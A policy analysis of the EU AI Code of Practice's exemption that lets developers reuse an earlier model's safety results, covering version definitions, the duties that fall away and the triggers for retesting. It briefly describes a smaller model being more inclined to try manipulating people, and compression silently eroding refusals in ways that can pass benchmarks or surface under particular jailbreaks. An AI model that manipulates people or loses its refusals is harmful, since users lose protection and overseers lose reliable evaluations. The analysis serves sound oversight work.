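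The case for accepting an earlier model's results is weaker for risks that depend on how a model tends to behave. Members of a family can go through different training, as the K2-Horizon models did. A smaller model may be less able to manipulate people but more likely to try. If the developer skipped a stage of safety training for one model, the exemption should not apply, because the difference is known. But models given the same training could still behave differently, and the developer could miss it.

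The first question for a compressed release is whether it counts as a separate model. Under the chapter's glossary, one "model" can have many versions, such as versions fine-tuned for different purposes or with different safeguards. In a risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with the fewest safeguards and those in wide use, but when a developer compares two models under Appendix 2, it means a single version.

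A 4-bit build would therefore probably count as another version of the model the developer has already assessed. The developer's report must describe such versions and how their risks and safeguards differ. If the developer ran the comparison on the 4-bit build, the benchmark condition would be easy to meet, because compression rarely makes a model more capable. Meeting it would prove little, since Kadadekar found that refusals can collapse while general quality holds.

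Simply adding a refusal benchmark does not solve this. The condition is met when scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, so if the score is the share of harmful requests refused, a model that has stopped refusing passes. The wording makes sense for capability tests, where a lower score means less danger. For a refusal test, a developer would have to measure harmful answers instead. Even then, a short test in English might miss a loss of refusals in Korean, or one that appears only under a particular jailbreak.

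Defenders of the rule can reply that benchmarks were never meant to justify the exemption on their own. The condition on known differences explicitly covers tendencies and safeguards, and published results on compression make a loss of refusals foreseeable, so a developer who hasn't checked for one would struggle to claim the exemption. The safety margin must also allow for missing information. The rule has a reasonable purpose, too. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Campos describes the clause as "pretty broad ranging" and says it helps keep the Code focused on the frontier.

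This is a fair reply for differences that developers already know about, but it is less convincing for the rest. Developers discover differences in behaviour mostly by testing for them, and the exemption removes some of the people who would test.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code, shows how a developer can use similar scores more cautiously. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took precautions because they thought their models might have reached a dangerous level of biological capability. Under the template, a developer presumes that a new model with similar scores on biological tests has reached that level too, unless later evidence shows otherwise. If that presumption is wrong, the developer has installed safeguards it did not need, whereas wrongly presuming that a model is safe puts the public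 at risk.

### What the developer no longer has to do

The exemption removes four duties, some of them only under further conditions.

| Duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model for a risk | The model qualifies for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, so that they can study that risk | The model qualifies for that risk |
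| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months (for the developer's most capable models) | The model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified |
| Publish a summary of the model's report, where this is needed to assess or reduce risk | The model is similarly safe or safer |

The developer can also stop publishing a summary of its general safety framework, but only if all its models qualify. It still has to look for risks, monitor the model after release and send the AI Office a report on it. That report must explain how the reference model and the new model each meet their criteria.

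The AI Office can therefore check whether a developer has used the rule properly, but the public may never learn that the developer used it. No developer appears to have announced that it relies on Appendix 2, but a qualifying model needs no published summary, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence of how often developers rely on it.

It is also unclear whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. The requirement of a full assessment suggests it can't, because such a model may have skipped the outside evaluation. If it can become the reference, small permitted increases could add up over several releases.

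The guidance published in 2026 has mostly dealt with other clauses. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. In July, the signatories and the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which generally let a developer argue that its model adds little to the risks that other models already pose. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), a German report on the meeting, the AI Office will accept these only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Given this view, the AI Office may well read Appendix 2 strictly too.

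The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). It asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions.

### When a model has to be tested again

An accepted result also needs an expiry condition. The Code has several, summarised here.

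| Event | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| The model reaches a point set in advance, such as an amount of training or a new group of users | Run lighter tests, which can be automated |
| The developer is about to put a new model on the market | Complete the full risk assessment |
| The developer makes a change that materially undermines the case for the model's safety | Repeat the assessment and update the report before releasing the change |
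| A serious incident or other new evidence materially undermines that case | Repeat the assessment and update the report within a reasonable time |
| Six months pass, for one of the developer's most capable models | Repeat the assessment and update the report, with some exceptions |

A developer repeating an assessment can keep the parts of the old one that are still appropriate. The Code's examples of changes that might undermine the safety case are further post-training, access to more tools and the use of more computation to answer. GPT-5.4 Pro fits the last example well. Even if Pro only adds scaffolding, the Code would require OpenAI to consider whether the added computation had materially changed the model's capabilities.

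OpenAI's framework, published on May 28, 2026, serves as both its public summary for the EU's Code and the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act calls for. OpenAI commits to running a set of scalable tests on every covered model before deployment, and more expensive ones, such as expert red-teaming, when it has to judge whether a model has reached a risk threshold. As the Code asks, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety may no longer hold. The value of this list depends on how well the developer anticipates those conditions. "A new version of the model" would be a weak entry, because OpenAI can update a model without changing its name, as it did with GPT-5.5 Instant on the day it published the framework. An outsider could much more easily hold the company to "any change to the weights, the default reasoning effort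 or the system prompt."

Most of the Code's triggers depend on the word "materially", and a developer often can't tell whether a change is material without testing it. Even a developer that tests may miss the effect, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Code's limit on answer length. The lighter tests are supposed to deal with this, since a developer can run them after every change and start a full assessment if the results shift. They need to cover refusals and other behaviour, or they will miss the same changes that the benchmark condition misses.

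Triggers also work only for changes that somebody notices. A mistake sent Claude users to the wrong servers in August 2025, and Microsoft's customers got no warning that Azure was ignoring their reasoning setting. A developer who wants to catch changes like these has to keep testing the copies that serve the public, even when nothing is supposed to have changed.
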